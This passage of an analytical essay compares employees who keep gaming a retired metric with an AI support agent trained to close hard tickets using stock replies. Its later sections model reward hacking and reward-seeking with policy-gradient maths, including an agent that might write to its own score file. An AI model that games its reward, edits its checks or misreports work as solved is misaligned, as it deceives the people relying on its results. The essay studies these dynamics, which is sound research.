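This is about as close as the evidence comes to Nadia's case. The companies learned that a particular trick no longer paid, and they dropped it. Premise 2 holds here, but it did Medicare little good. Medicare still paid by the number of visits, so the companies re-planned around the new thresholds and kept gaming the system in another form.

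It is less clear who did the re-planning. AAPC's *Expect Therapy Pay Changes in Wake of Senate Report* notes that three of the four companies had documents in which they "encouraged therapists to target the most profitable number of therapy visits". A therapist who was used to stopping at 10 may have changed only because a manager asked for 14. Organisations can break their employees' habits this way if someone at the top is watching the payment rules. A supervisor on the support desk who reads the memo could do the same for Ruth.

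### The New York Regents exams

New York's high-school students must pass the Regents exams to graduate. Until reforms began in 2011, teachers at the student's own school marked them. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the main pass mark is 65, though a 55 counted towards a basic diploma that the state was phasing out. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues examined 1.6 million exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. Far too many papers scored just above a pass mark, and far too few just below it.

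To estimate how many scores teachers had inflated, Dee and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the scores further from the pass marks and used it to work out how many papers should have landed at each score close by. They took the average of the shortfall below the mark and the surplus at or just above it as the number of inflated papers. Then they calculated

share inflated = inflated papers / papers expected in the range around the pass mark

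The share was 43.9%, or about 6% of all the exams. The city's younger pupils also took high-stakes tests with fixed pass marks, but the state marked those centrally, and the distribution of scores showed no jump at the pass mark.

Official pressure on schools does not seem to explain the inflated scores. In 2001 and 2002, teachers were already inflating 60.0% of the scores near a pass mark. The federal No Child Left Behind Act made schools answerable for their results from 2002–03, and the city later began to grade schools from A to F, largely on Regents pass rates. From 2008 to 2010, with both systems in place, teachers inflated 42.4% of those scores.

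Schools under more pressure did not cheat noticeably more. Schools that had missed their federal target inflated 44.1% of scores near a pass mark, compared with 43.8% at schools that had met it. The share was 43.4% at schools the city had graded D or F, and 42.1% at those graded A or B. In an experiment, the city offered randomly chosen schools up to $3,000 per union staff member for meeting goals that included Regents pass rates. Teachers at those schools inflated 41.3% of scores near a pass mark, slightly less than the 44.2% at schools without the offer.

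Dee and colleagues conclude, partly by elimination, that many teachers wanted to spare their students the consequences of narrowly failing. Consistent with this, students with poor behaviour or attendance were less likely to get the extra points, so the markers seem to have considered who the student was. An inflated score raised students' chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points, but it also made them 9.8 percentage points less likely to meet the requirements for a more advanced diploma, probably because they moved on without having learned the basics.

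The practice also depended on which teachers a school had. Dee and colleagues compared how much each school inflated scores in each subject in 2004–06 and in 2007–09. When all of a subject's teachers had stayed, a ten-point difference between two schools in the earlier period predicted a difference of about nine points in the later one. The earlier rate barely predicted the later one when none of the teachers had stayed. Generous marking looks like a lasting trait of these teachers, and it did not depend on what the school would gain.

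The inflation fell sharply after the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of the scores in February 2011. In May the state ordered schools to stop re-marking papers that fell just short, which its own guidelines had required in maths and science until then. Teachers had inflated between 60% and 75% of the scores just around 65 in June 2010, but only about 15% in June 2011. The following year the city tried out central marking, in which teachers from other schools graded the papers, at about half of its high schools. Inflation at those schools fell from 17.2% to 0.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while at schools that still marked their own papers it fell only from 13.0% to 12.3%. By June 2013 all papers were marked centrally and the inflation had disappeared.

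In the simple model, b had mattered little all along. The teachers were motivated by v, their wish to help the student, and the reforms raised k until they could no longer act on that wish. The ban on second marking removed an easy opportunity, and the press coverage must have made the remaining ones riskier. Central marking then took the papers away from the teachers.

At the lower pass mark, the teachers' reason for gaming disappeared instead. Students who started high school before the autumn of 2005 could get the basic diploma with 55 in each core exam, but the state raised the requirement for each later year group, and from 2008 almost everyone needed 65. Inflation at 55 faded as fewer students could gain from it, before the state had banned second marking or moved any papers, so the teachers were not inflating scores merely out of habit. They re-planned, as premise 2 says employees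 do, but in response to what the score was worth to their students.

Scrapping school grades and staff bonuses would probably have done very little to end the gaming in New York. Central marking worked whatever the teachers' motives were, so it may have left those motives unchanged. Nobody has tested what would happen if schools marked their own papers again.

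## Metrics that outlive their incentive among people

The home health companies and the New York teachers both gave up a particular trick once it no longer benefited them or their students. Other people carry on, as Ruth on the support desk does from habit. Laboratory evidence suggests that most people can override a habit if they have time to think. A retired metric can also affect behaviour through slower processes. Staff may have come to mistake the number for the aim, or to value it for its own sake. The incentive may have changed their idea of what is acceptable. The organisation may also have selected its staff and arranged their work to suit the number, and changing the bonuses does not undo either.

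Most research on these effects looks at people while the incentive is running, or compares people on different pay schemes. Premise 2, that employees re-plan, is about what the same people do after the incentive ends, so it matters whether the researchers in each study continued to observe them.

### Mistaking the number for the aim

Suppose Hana, a fifth member of the support desk, reads the memo and keeps closing hard tickets within a day. She does this because she thinks that is what good service means, not for the bonus or out of habit.

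Surrogation occurs when managers confuse the measures of their firm's strategy with the strategy itself. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) coined the term in *Lost in Translation* and drew on psychology to explain it. People who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing, so a manager who is asked whether customers are satisfied may answer with the satisfaction score. Choi and colleagues predicted that managers would do this most often if their pay depended on a single measure of an aim, and less often if it depended on several measures of the same aim. Two experiments supported this prediction. Scores that disagree may remind people that no score is the aim itself.

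*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), a second paper by the same researchers, found that people who helped choose a strategy surrogated less. Deliberating about the strategy did not reduce surrogation by itself, which surprised the researchers. If that carries over to the support desk, a meeting to discuss what good service means would do little to reduce Hana's surrogation unless she also had a say in the decision.

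Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 people recruited online to read a short business case and make decisions as managers. Those on performance pay surrogated significantly more than those on fixed pay. It made no difference whether the company in the case had a culture of control or flexibility. But the people on fixed pay had never earned anything from the measure, so their results can't show what Hana will do now that her bonus has ended.

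Most surrogation experiments have this limitation because they end while the incentive is still in place. The 2012 experiments appear to be an exception. Later summaries report that participants kept surrogating after the incentive was removed, even when a new pay scheme made it costly to pursue the measure. If so, premise 2 failed for those participants, at least for as long as the experiment lasted. But a laboratory task is very different from a year of bonuses followed by a month without them, and the result could mislead in either direction because participants had little time to learn the mistake or to unlearn it.

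The accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley found one way that gaming a measure might produce a lasting belief. People paid on a single measure distorted their decisions to suit it, which led them to change their beliefs about how much the measure contributed to the real outcome. They may have been trying to reconcile their beliefs with their actions. Hana, similarly, may have started sending stock replies for the money and then persuaded herself that customers like a quick answer. When Bentley let people explain their decisions in writing, they distorted those decisions less and surrogated less.

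Managers may surrogate, or treat a measure as the goal itself, even when their pay doesn't depend on it. *Surrogation*, a research talk on measurement and cognitive effort, reports that managers did this when they merely had a measure in front of them. A company that ends the bonus but leaves everyone's closing rate on the screen may therefore have removed only one of the causes.

The same talk presents evidence that surrogating takes less mental effort than avoiding it, and a brain-imaging experiment is consistent with this. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024) recorded brain activity while people read phrases about measures and phrases about strategic aims. The phrases about measures produced more activity in regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones. People with greater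 brain activity and slower responses surrogated less. They may have been more careful to begin with, so the result doesn't prove that slowing Hana down would stop her from surrogating. It does suggest that she is more likely to notice her mistake when work is quiet than when forty tickets are waiting.

The Scottish doctors are evidence against any strong version of this claim, since most of their figures fell even though Scotland went on collecting them. If the doctors had come to mistake the indicators for good care, that belief was not strong enough to keep most of the figures from falling.

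### Wanting the number for itself

Luis likes a high closing rate but, unlike Hana, doesn't mistake it for helping customers. He could agree that a customer who got a stock reply was not helped and still feel pleased when the rate goes up. Evidence that customers are unhappy should change Hana's behaviour but may not change his. An experimenter who defines surrogation by how people act could easily count both of them as examples of it.

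*Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), by the sociologist Robert Merton, describes one way people end up like Luis. In what Merton called the displacement of goals, officials adopt a rule as a means to some purpose, and following the rule eventually becomes an end in itself. This happens because a bureaucracy needs reliable officials, so it teaches them to feel more strongly about procedure than the work requires. One of Merton's examples is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian-born pilot who flew for the American explorer Richard Byrd. American officials held that Balchen could not become a citizen because his time in Antarctica on Byrd's expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence he needed.

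The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a different process in *Value Capture* (2024). A person whose values are rich and subtle, or becoming so, enters a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and that version takes over the person's practical reasoning. For instance, someone buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring about the step count.

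In Merton's account of goal displacement, an organisation gives an official both a rule and its purpose, and the official's loyalty shifts from the purpose to the rule. The official may never have cared personally about the purpose. Value capture requires people to have had a fuller value of their own and to have let a ready-made one replace it. If Luis took the job for the salary and learned that good employees close tickets within a day, his case is goal displacement. If he took it because he liked solving people's problems, and his mood after work now depends on the closing rate, it is value capture.

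A manager might need to treat the two employees differently. The loyal official may become loyal to a new procedure once the company has one. The employee who used to like solving problems could come to value a new number just as he did the old one, so it might help him more to work with a few customers until their problems are fixed. Both employees have come to pursue the closing rate for its own sake, although it was meant to stand in for the real aim. Machine-learning researchers might call it a valued proxy.

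Neither Merton nor Nguyen tested what happens after a metric is retired. Merton argued from how bureaucracies train their officials, and Nguyen's examples mostly concern numbers that people can still see. People who wear fitness trackers, for example, pursue step counts without being paid for them, so their pursuit doesn't depend on payment. But they see the count every day, and may lose interest within a week of losing the device. Campbell's remark that body counts became a military goal in Vietnam also concerns a metric still in use, since American units had to report them.

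### A changed sense of what is acceptable

The best-known field evidence that behaviour can outlast an incentive comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of parents at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, between January and June 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late a teacher had to stay with the children. For the first four weeks, research assistants only recorded how many parents were late. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres announced that the fine was cancelled, and the count continued for four more weeks.

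These averages come from the weekly figures that Gneezy and Rustichini give for each centre:

| Weeks | Late arrivals per week, centres with the fine | Late arrivals per week, other centres |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (no fine anywhere) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8 (fine) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–12 (fine) | 17.6 | 9.1 |
| 13–16 (fine) | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| 17–20 (fine cancelled) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

The fine made lateness more common, and lateness stayed high after the fine ended. The small drop in the last row is well within normal week-to-week variation. All six centres had more late arrivals in the last four weeks than in the first four, and at five of them the number had at least doubled.

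Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say they cannot decide between them from their data. One is that the fine gave parents information. Before it, parents didn't know what a centre would do if they were late too often, and it might have excluded their child. They took the fine to mean that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and they still knew this after the fine was removed. On this account, the parents re-planned as premise 2 says people do, and they kept coming late because what they had learned about the centre was still true.

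The other explanation is about norms. At first parents saw a teacher who stayed behind as doing them a favour, and they didn't want to take advantage. The fine turned the favour into a service they could buy without guilt. When the price fell to zero, they kept using it. Gneezy and Rustichini summarise the norm as "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and concede that they need three norms to explain three facts. They also mention that lateness might sustain itself, because one more late parent makes almost no difference to a teacher if several others are already late.

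Something similar could happen on the support desk. Sending a stock reply is less work than spending three days tracing a fault, with or without a bonus. Before the bonus, conscience or fear of the supervisor may have stopped people from sending one. A year in which everybody sent them and nobody got into trouble could remove both, and the memo ending the £2 bonus does not restore people's conscience. In the agency model, this would be a lasting fall in k, the cost of gaming.

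The parents, however, were customers of the day-care centres, which did not employ them or judge their work. Their lateness was the behaviour the fine was meant to discourage, rather than a way of gaming a metric. The study shows, for six centres over four weeks, that an incentive can change behaviour in a way that persists after the incentive is removed.

Attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. In *Is a fine still a price?* (2020), Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to people in an online survey and asked what they would do. Some read about one of two fines, and others about a measure that appealed to social norms. A second survey did the same with honesty on tax returns. In both, people said they would break the rule less often under a fine, and they returned to their original answers once the fine was gone. Unlike most surrogation experiments,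 these surveys covered the period after the incentive, and they support premise 2. However, respondents were predicting their own conduct, and few people could predict that they would stop feeling bad about being late after three months of paying for it.

Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, observed participants who accepted payment for a task and could then break the contract, which left a partner with extra work. Average performance was the same whether breaking the contract cost nothing, a small fine or a fine proportional to the harm, but selfish participants worked more under a fine and those who cared more about others worked less. In a further version, the fine went to the experimenter, so it no longer looked like a payment to the partner for the extra work, and participants who cared more about others kept to the contract more often. This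 is good evidence that people can treat a fine as a price. However, the study compared different contracts and did not follow anyone after a fine ended.

### People and routines the organisation keeps

An organisation can go on gaming a metric after retiring it, even if no individual employee's habits have changed. Suppose that 30 of 100 support staff are quick closers by temperament, who would send stock replies whatever the pay. Each year the company dismisses the ten people with the lowest closing rates, all of them careful workers, and hires ten more from the same pool, three of whom are quick closers. After three years, 39 of the 100 staff are quick closers. When the company retires the metric, employees who sent stock replies only for the money stop, but these 39 continue, and some of them may by now be supervisors who decide whom to promote.

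Ringer's comparison of training to dog breeding fits this process well. The company has changed its staff without changing any individual employee, much as a breeder changes a kennel without teaching any of the dogs. An organisation that selects by a metric is therefore more like a trained policy than its individual employees necessarily are. The remedy is also similar, since the organisation can select for something else and wait for its staff to change.

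Routines can also keep a metric in use after its incentive ends. Barbara Levitt and James March argued in *Organizational Learning* (1988) that organisations store what they have learned in routines, which can survive the departure of the people who devised them. On the support desk, the software might still sort the queue by hours left until the one-day mark and list the stock reply first in the menu. A weekly meeting might still open with the closing rate. A new employee who starts on 2 March and has never earned a bonus could pick up the stock reply on the first morning by choosing the first item in the menu.

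The New York exams allow a rough comparison of whether a practice persists through people or through routines. Generous marking disappeared as the earlier teachers left, whereas new teachers should have picked it up if schools had passed it on as a local custom. Routine also mattered, because the state required re-marking in some subjects, which gave teachers a chance to find the missing points.

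### Token counts at Meta

In 2026 Meta retired a metric that some of its staff had been gaming, the number of AI tokens each employee used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and companies commonly pay for AI by the token. Meta wanted its staff to take up AI tools, and it is much easier to count tokens than to measure how well people use the tools. According to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews*, the company also ran dashboards that tracked adoption across teams and an internal game with badges for AI milestones.

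One employee then built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics". Munis (2026) reported in *Fortune* that it tracked more than 85,000 people, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Some left AI agents running for hours just to raise their totals, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*.

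Meta retired the token count in stages. The leaderboard closed in April, two days after the press reported on it. That month Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff in a memo that nobody should use AI tools just for the sake of it and that token use did not measure anyone's impact. The count formally ended on 1 September, when two executives told engineers in a memo that Meta would not judge them by token counts or adoption dashboards. The Chinese journalist 龙玥 describes both memos in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, drawing on reporting by The Information.

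Token use did not fall after April. A June memo quoted in 机器之心's *员工骂高管、限token使用量、扎克伯格承认犯错* (2026) said that AI use was growing exponentially and would cost Meta billions of dollars that year. Meta planned budgets and spending caps in response. There is only weak evidence that this growth was gaming that outlived its reward. Staff had no formal assurance until September that token counts would stay out of their evaluations, so they might still have benefited from padding them. Real work was also using more tokens. By September, AI agents were helping with 93% of Meta's code changes, and the total doesn't separate tokens used to fix faults from tokens used by agents left running overnight.

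After the September memo, some employees said they were relieved not to feel pressure to use AI constantly, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*, which relays reporting by *Wired*. They sound like Nadia, who gamed the closing rate only while doing so was rewarded. But Meta was also encouraging staff to try Hatch, its own agent, which uses more tokens than ordinary chatbots and coding tools, so total use could rise even if all the padding had stopped. Testing premise 2 would require counting the padding itself before and after the memo, which none of these reports does.

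Lopopolo (2026), in a *Quartz* article that applies Goodhart's law to token counts, treats the episode as surrogation, with token use turning from a sign of AI adoption into the objective. That may describe managers who took a high total to mean that their company had been transformed. It fits people who pad their counts less well, since those who leave an agent running for hours to climb a ranking presumably know that it isn't achieving anything.

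It can be hard to convince employees that a metric has been retired, and those who doubt it still have an incentive to meet it. Amazon told staff that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but Fortune (2026) reports that several employees told the *Financial Times* they feared managers were watching it anyway.

In May, Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people, about a tenth of its workforce. *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that 26 employees sued, alleging that Meta had considered token use and AI activity in choosing whom to dismiss, and that the count kept running while people were on medical or parental leave. If they are right, a memo in September could change how Meta judges the employees who stayed, but it would not reverse the May dismissals that were based on the count.

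### How much this matters beside ordinary compliance

A sceptic could accept that these effects occur and still think them minor. The Scottish doctors, the home health companies and most of the students who earned gold and diamonds changed what they did soon after the incentive changed, and the people Metcalf and colleagues surveyed said they would too. The opposing evidence consists of one field study of six day-care centres, some laboratory work that mostly ended when the pay did, and two persuasive essays.

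This is probably true of the typical employee, but an average can fall steeply while a minority carries on as before. If 90 of 100 support staff are like Nadia and ten are like Luis, unsolved closures will drop by about nine tenths after the memo, and the company will reasonably call the change a success. The remaining tenth will continue for as long as Luis and the others like him stay. Some of the ten-visit episodes that remained at Almost Family may likewise have come from therapists who were used to giving ten.

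Persistent behaviour is also easy to miss, because an organisation that retires a metric has less reason to keep collecting it. Scotland kept collecting its data for three years, which is why the research includes its doctors. Where researchers did find behaviour that outlasted its incentive, the effect was large. Late arrivals in Haifa were still more than twice their original level a month after the fine ended.

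A company with many support desks could find out how common this is among its own staff. It would end the bonus everywhere, hide the closing rate at half the desks, and have someone check a random sample of closed tickets each month to see whether the fault was really fixed. If unsolved closures became less common only where the rate was hidden, then seeing the rate was enough to keep people chasing it. If the same few people kept closing unsolved tickets whether or not they could see the rate, they would be quick closers like Ruth and Luis. If such people are a minority, the contrast with AI models still holds, as long as the models keep gaming a retired metric more often than the staff do.

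## How training stores a reward in a policy, and what happens when the reward changes

When the company retired its metric on 1 March, the support agent was closing 90% of hard tickets without solving them. Whether and how quickly that share falls depends on what the developers do with the agent next and how often it still tries to solve them. For a simplified agent, we can work out the exact answers with basic calculus.

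### How a reward changes a policy

Suppose the agent can do only a few things with a hard ticket, such as trace the fault or send the stock reply, and each of them earns a fixed reward. Researchers call a problem like this, with one situation and several actions, a bandit, after the one-armed bandits in casinos. The simplified agent has one adjustable number for each action, the action's logit θ(a). The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

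π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(b))

Softmax normalizes over all the actions, so their probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If an agent sends the stock reply nine times as often as it traces the fault, the logit for the stock reply is about 2.2 higher.

If action a earns the reward r(a), the agent's average reward is

J = Σ π(a) × r(a)

Policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use on language models, change each logit in proportion to the effect that a small increase in it would have on J. Increasing θ(a) raises the probability of a at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)), and lowers the probability of every other action b at the rate π(a)π(b). Multiplying each change by the action's reward and adding them up gives

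effect on J = π(a) × r(a) − π(a) × Σ π(b) × r(b) = π(a) × (r(a) − J)

The last bracket is the action's advantage, U(a), the amount by which it pays better than the agent's current average. Training therefore moves the logits by the rule

dθ(a)/dt = π(a) × U(a)

Each action's logit changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage, so an action whose reward is far above average gains almost nothing if the agent hardly ever takes it. Here t measures the amount of training, and with a learning rate of 0.01, a hundred updates make up one unit. Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, derives the same rule in a 2026 post about how much an agent's starting point matters.

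The support agent learned to give the stock reply by this rule, with a reward of 1 for that reply and 0 for honest work. The reply's logit rose by about 0.02 per unit of training at the starting share of 2%, and by 0.25 when the share reached 50%. The share took about 28 units to rise from 2% to 50%, then fewer than seven more to reach 90%.

### Whether the agent wants the reward

In the rule, the reward only scales the changes to the logits. When the agent handles a ticket, it computes its probabilities from the ticket and its weights, not from the reward. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* argues from this that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that the agent need not represent or want the reward for this to happen. To avoid the suggestion of pleasure, Turner proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater".

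The essay calls agents that do want reward "reward optimizers" and gives a test for them. A reward optimizer reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Suppose the support agent could either write a 1 into its score file and leave the ticket open, or close the ticket and get no score. A reward optimizer would edit the file, while an agent that had only learned to close tickets would close the ticket.

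Turner responds to the objection that an agent could think about reward early in training, and that training would then strengthen those thoughts. He gives the example of an agent that learns to put away rubbish in a blue room. The agent could also think early on that tidying leads to blue walls, yet few people would expect it to end up wanting blue walls. The argument covers only model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of learning to predict the world and planning with the predictions.

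An agent trained under this rule can still aim at reward. If thinking about the grader leads it to actions that score well, training strengthens that thinking. Turner allowed that varied training might favour it, because thoughts about reward could help on many tasks, while a particular trick helps on only one. In a later toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking comes to dominate when the training tasks are diverse enough, even if it starts out rare. Experiments on real models disagree so far. Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning can make a model seek reward more as training goes on, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

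The simplified agent has nothing but logits, so it cannot want anything. Its tricks can still outlast their reward.

### When nothing pushes against the trick

If the developers stop training the agent on 1 March, its logits and its share of stock replies stay the same. The essay *two notions of a goal* points out that an agent with a training cut-off only chooses actions once it is in use, whereas people keep learning while they act. Each stock reply that earns Ruth nothing gives her a chance to learn that such replies no longer pay, while the agent could send ten thousand of them without its policy changing.

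The developers might instead continue training with a reward that doesn't depend on closing times. If the new rollouts include no hard tickets, the simplified agent again stays the same. It also stays the same if the rollouts include hard tickets but its only two options, tracing the fault and sending the stock reply, earn the same reward. Both options then have an advantage of zero, so neither logit changes.

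When the agent has a third option, training on a reward that is neutral between honest work and gaming can increase the gaming. Suppose the developers now reward politeness. The stock reply and an honest answer are both polite and score 1, while a curt reply scores 0. The agent starts with 80% stock replies, 10% honest answers and 10% curt replies. Stock replies and honest answers have the same advantage, 0.1, but the agent sends eight times as many stock replies, so their logit rises eight times as fast. By the time curt replies have fallen from 10% to 1%, honest answers have fallen from 10% to 4%, and stock replies have risen to 95%.

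For any two actions i and j with the same reward, and so the same advantage U, the rule gives

d/dt log(π(i)/π(j)) = (π(i) − π(j)) × U

While the agent still has something worse to try, U is positive, and the likelier of two equally good actions increases its lead. Geodesic calls this "rich-get-richer dynamics". Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues proved it for agents that mix several fixed policies in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). Policies that earn less than the highest reward die out, and among those tied for the highest, the ones that start out likelier increase their lead. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop and proposes breaking it by scaling by the inverse of each outcome's probability, which cancels the factor that favours common actions.

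Luck can also determine which action an agent comes to favour. Geodesic ran simulations in which agents learned from limited batches of attempts and started out equally likely to choose either of two equally rewarded actions. In some runs the agent ended up favouring one action, and in others the other, depending on which it tried more often at first. Results varied more between runs when the batches were small and the updates large. Two companies could therefore train the same model on the same reward, one that favours neither action, and get agents with different habits.

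### When the new reward penalises the trick

Suppose the developers fine-tune the agent with a reward of 1 for a fix that the customer confirms and 0 for a stock reply. Let p be the probability of honest work and Δ the difference in reward, which here is 1. The agent's average reward is pΔ above that of the stock reply, so honest work has an advantage of (1 − p)Δ and the stock reply has an advantage of −pΔ. The logit for honest work then rises at the rate p(1 − p)Δ, and the logit for the stock reply falls just as fast. The gap between them changes at twice that rate. Since p changes by p(1 − p) for each unit change in the gap,

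dp/dt = 2Δ × p² × (1 − p)²

The p² is what makes recovery slow. One factor of p is there because training can reward honest work only when the agent does some. The other comes from the softmax formula, in which a given change in the logits hardly alters a probability that is already close to zero. Integrating from a starting value of p gives the time until the agent does honest work on half of its hard tickets:

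T = [1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p)] / 2Δ

If p is small, the first term dominates, so making honest work ten times rarer makes recovery roughly ten times longer.

| Honest work at the start | Units of training to reach one half (Δ = 1) | Chance that 64 rollouts include an honest one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 6.6 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 54 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 506 | 6% |

These times also get longer as the difference in reward shrinks. If a confirmed fix earned only 0.1 more than a stock reply, all the times in the table would be ten times as long.

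On 1 March the agent still did honest work on 10% of hard tickets, so it would need 6.6 units of training to return to 50% and 35 to return to its original 98%. Learning the trick also took 35 units, because the formula gives the same speed in both directions. Premise 5, that later training does not reliably undo the change, looks doubtful for this agent.

The effect would have looked stronger if the developers had kept the old reward for longer. Taking the agent from 99% to 99.9% stock replies would have needed about 450 more units of training and affected fewer than one hard ticket in a hundred, so a manager would barely have noticed. But the time needed to get back to 50% stock replies would have risen from 54 units to 506. Animal researchers disagree about whether overtraining makes a habit harder to give up, but in this model it does.

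### Batches without an honest attempt

The formula assumes that training follows the exact average effect of each action, but in practice developers estimate that effect from a batch of rollouts. If honest work has a probability of 0.001, only about 6% of batches of 64 rollouts on hard tickets contain at least one honest rollout.

Many training methods score each rollout against the average of its batch. If all 64 rollouts are stock replies, each scores 0, the average is 0, and the policy doesn't change. The agent has to do something better before it can learn anything, whereas an employee who relies on stored values can learn that a stock reply is worthless just by sending it.

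The average speed of learning is still nearly what the formula gives, because the rare batch with an honest rollout produces a much larger change than usual. Progress comes in occasional jumps, so a developer who gives up after ten batches will quite likely have seen none. GRPO, a common method for training language models, can make these jumps bigger by also dividing by the spread of the scores, which makes the update about eight times as strong when one rollout in 64 is honest.

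Training can also learn from a batch of identical failures if it compares each score with a fixed number, called a baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, a stock reply that scores 0 counts as −0.5, so even a batch of 64 stock replies pushes the agent slightly towards doing something else. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) found that two baselines could produce quite different learning even when the estimates were equally noisy. A high baseline makes the agent less likely to repeat what it has just done, while a low one counts even poor results as successes, so the agent commits early to whatever it happened to try.

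### Stuck on the second-best action

If honest work and the stock reply are the only two actions, training always makes honest work more likely, however slowly. With a third action, training can make honest work less likely even though it earns the highest reward. Mei and Osband (2026) explain how this happens in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. They say a policy is in a corner when it nearly always takes the same action, because it lies close to a corner of the triangle that shows every possible mix of three actions.

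One of their examples has three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. On the support desk, these could be a proper fix, a workaround that hides the fault for a few weeks, and the stock reply. The agent starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, so its average reward is 0.149. The fix has the larger advantage over that average, 0.851 against 0.751 for the workaround. But the agent tries the workaround five times as often, so the workaround's logit rises more than four times as fast. The policy moves towards the workaround, and ordinary policy-gradient training needs over 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

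A manager who counted only stock replies would think the retraining had worked. The home health companies similarly stopped aiming for a tenth visit and moved to the next profitable number of visits, although they did so by reading the payment rules.

The agent stays with the workaround for so long partly because it still makes bad choices now and then. Suppose it offers the workaround on 97% of hard tickets, sends the stock reply on 2% and does the proper fix on 1%. The occasional stock replies pull its average reward down to 0.885, just below the 0.9 that a workaround earns. The workaround's advantage is only 0.015, but the agent chooses it nearly all the time, so its logit rises at about 0.0146 per unit. The proper fix has an advantage of 0.115 and a probability of 0.01, so its logit rises at 0.00115, about a thirteenth as fast, and the fix becomes rarer even though the reward favours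 it.

Mei and Osband call this self-trapping. Near this corner, the logit for the fix rises faster than the logit for the workaround only if the agent does the fix at least four times as often as it sends the stock reply. The required ratio grows as the best action's lead over the second-best shrinks. They also measured how long an agent took to escape as they narrowed the lead from 0.5 to 0.01, and found that halving the lead more than doubled the time.

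The same arithmetic can protect good behaviour. Geodesic considers an agent that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly and has a hack that always works, so honest work earns 0.8 on average and the hack earns 1. If the hack starts rare enough, the agent learns honest work first. With enough further training it still switches to the hack, and when batches are small, an unlucky early sample can make it switch sooner. By the two-action formula, a hack with a starting probability of 0.001 and a reward lead of 0.2 would need about 2,500 units to reach a probability of one half. Developers who stopped training before then would have an honest agent, even though their reward favoured hacking.

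### Faster ways out

In these bandits, training does eventually find the best action. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, give a guarantee for training that follows exact averages at a suitable learning rate. After t updates, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

5 / (c² × t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. When the agent learns from samples, the shortfall still tends towards zero, in the sense that any lasting gap becomes less and less likely.

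The guarantee is very weak for rare actions. If c is 0.001, it takes 50 million updates to guarantee that the agent is within 0.1 of the best average reward. The two-action formula gives a much lower figure, about 1,300 updates at the same learning rate. Turner doubts that such theorems apply to real training, because they assume a learner that explores far more than any sensible agent would. If they held for people, anyone who would find a drug rewarding enough would eventually take it, even if it were on the other side of the world.

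Developers can shorten the wait for honest work to reappear by adding an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping a policy varied. With a bonus of weight τ, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r(a)/τ), where r(a) is the action's reward. If the developers had used τ = 0.2 under the old reward, honest work would have levelled off at about 0.7% however long they trained. Getting it back to half under the new reward, without the bonus, would then have taken no more than about 79 units. But an agent trained with the bonus on the new reward would keep sending stock replies to 0.7% of hard tickets, because the bonus also rewards variety that nobody wants.

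The developers could address the shortage more directly by writing proper fixes for a few hundred hard tickets and training on those along with the agent's own attempts. Chung and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to agents learning only from their own attempts, since bad updates lead to worse attempts, which lead to more bad updates. They prove that training settles on the best action if the agent is made to sample every action often enough. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) also finds that data from outside the current policy can speed up learning in bandits under certain conditions.

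Natural policy gradient offers another remedy. It removes the factor π(a) from the rule, so each logit moves in proportion to reward alone, however rare the action. With exact averages, the probability of honest work would rise from 0.001 to one half in 6.9 units instead of 506. But a sampled version has to make very large changes whenever it samples a rare action, and it can raise the probability of the action it has just tried too much. Mei and colleagues prove that it can settle permanently on any of the actions, including the worst. When Chung and colleagues ran it 100 times on a choice between rewards of 1 and 0, with a low baseline, between 5% and 22% of the runs settled on the action that earned nothing, and larger updates made this more likely.

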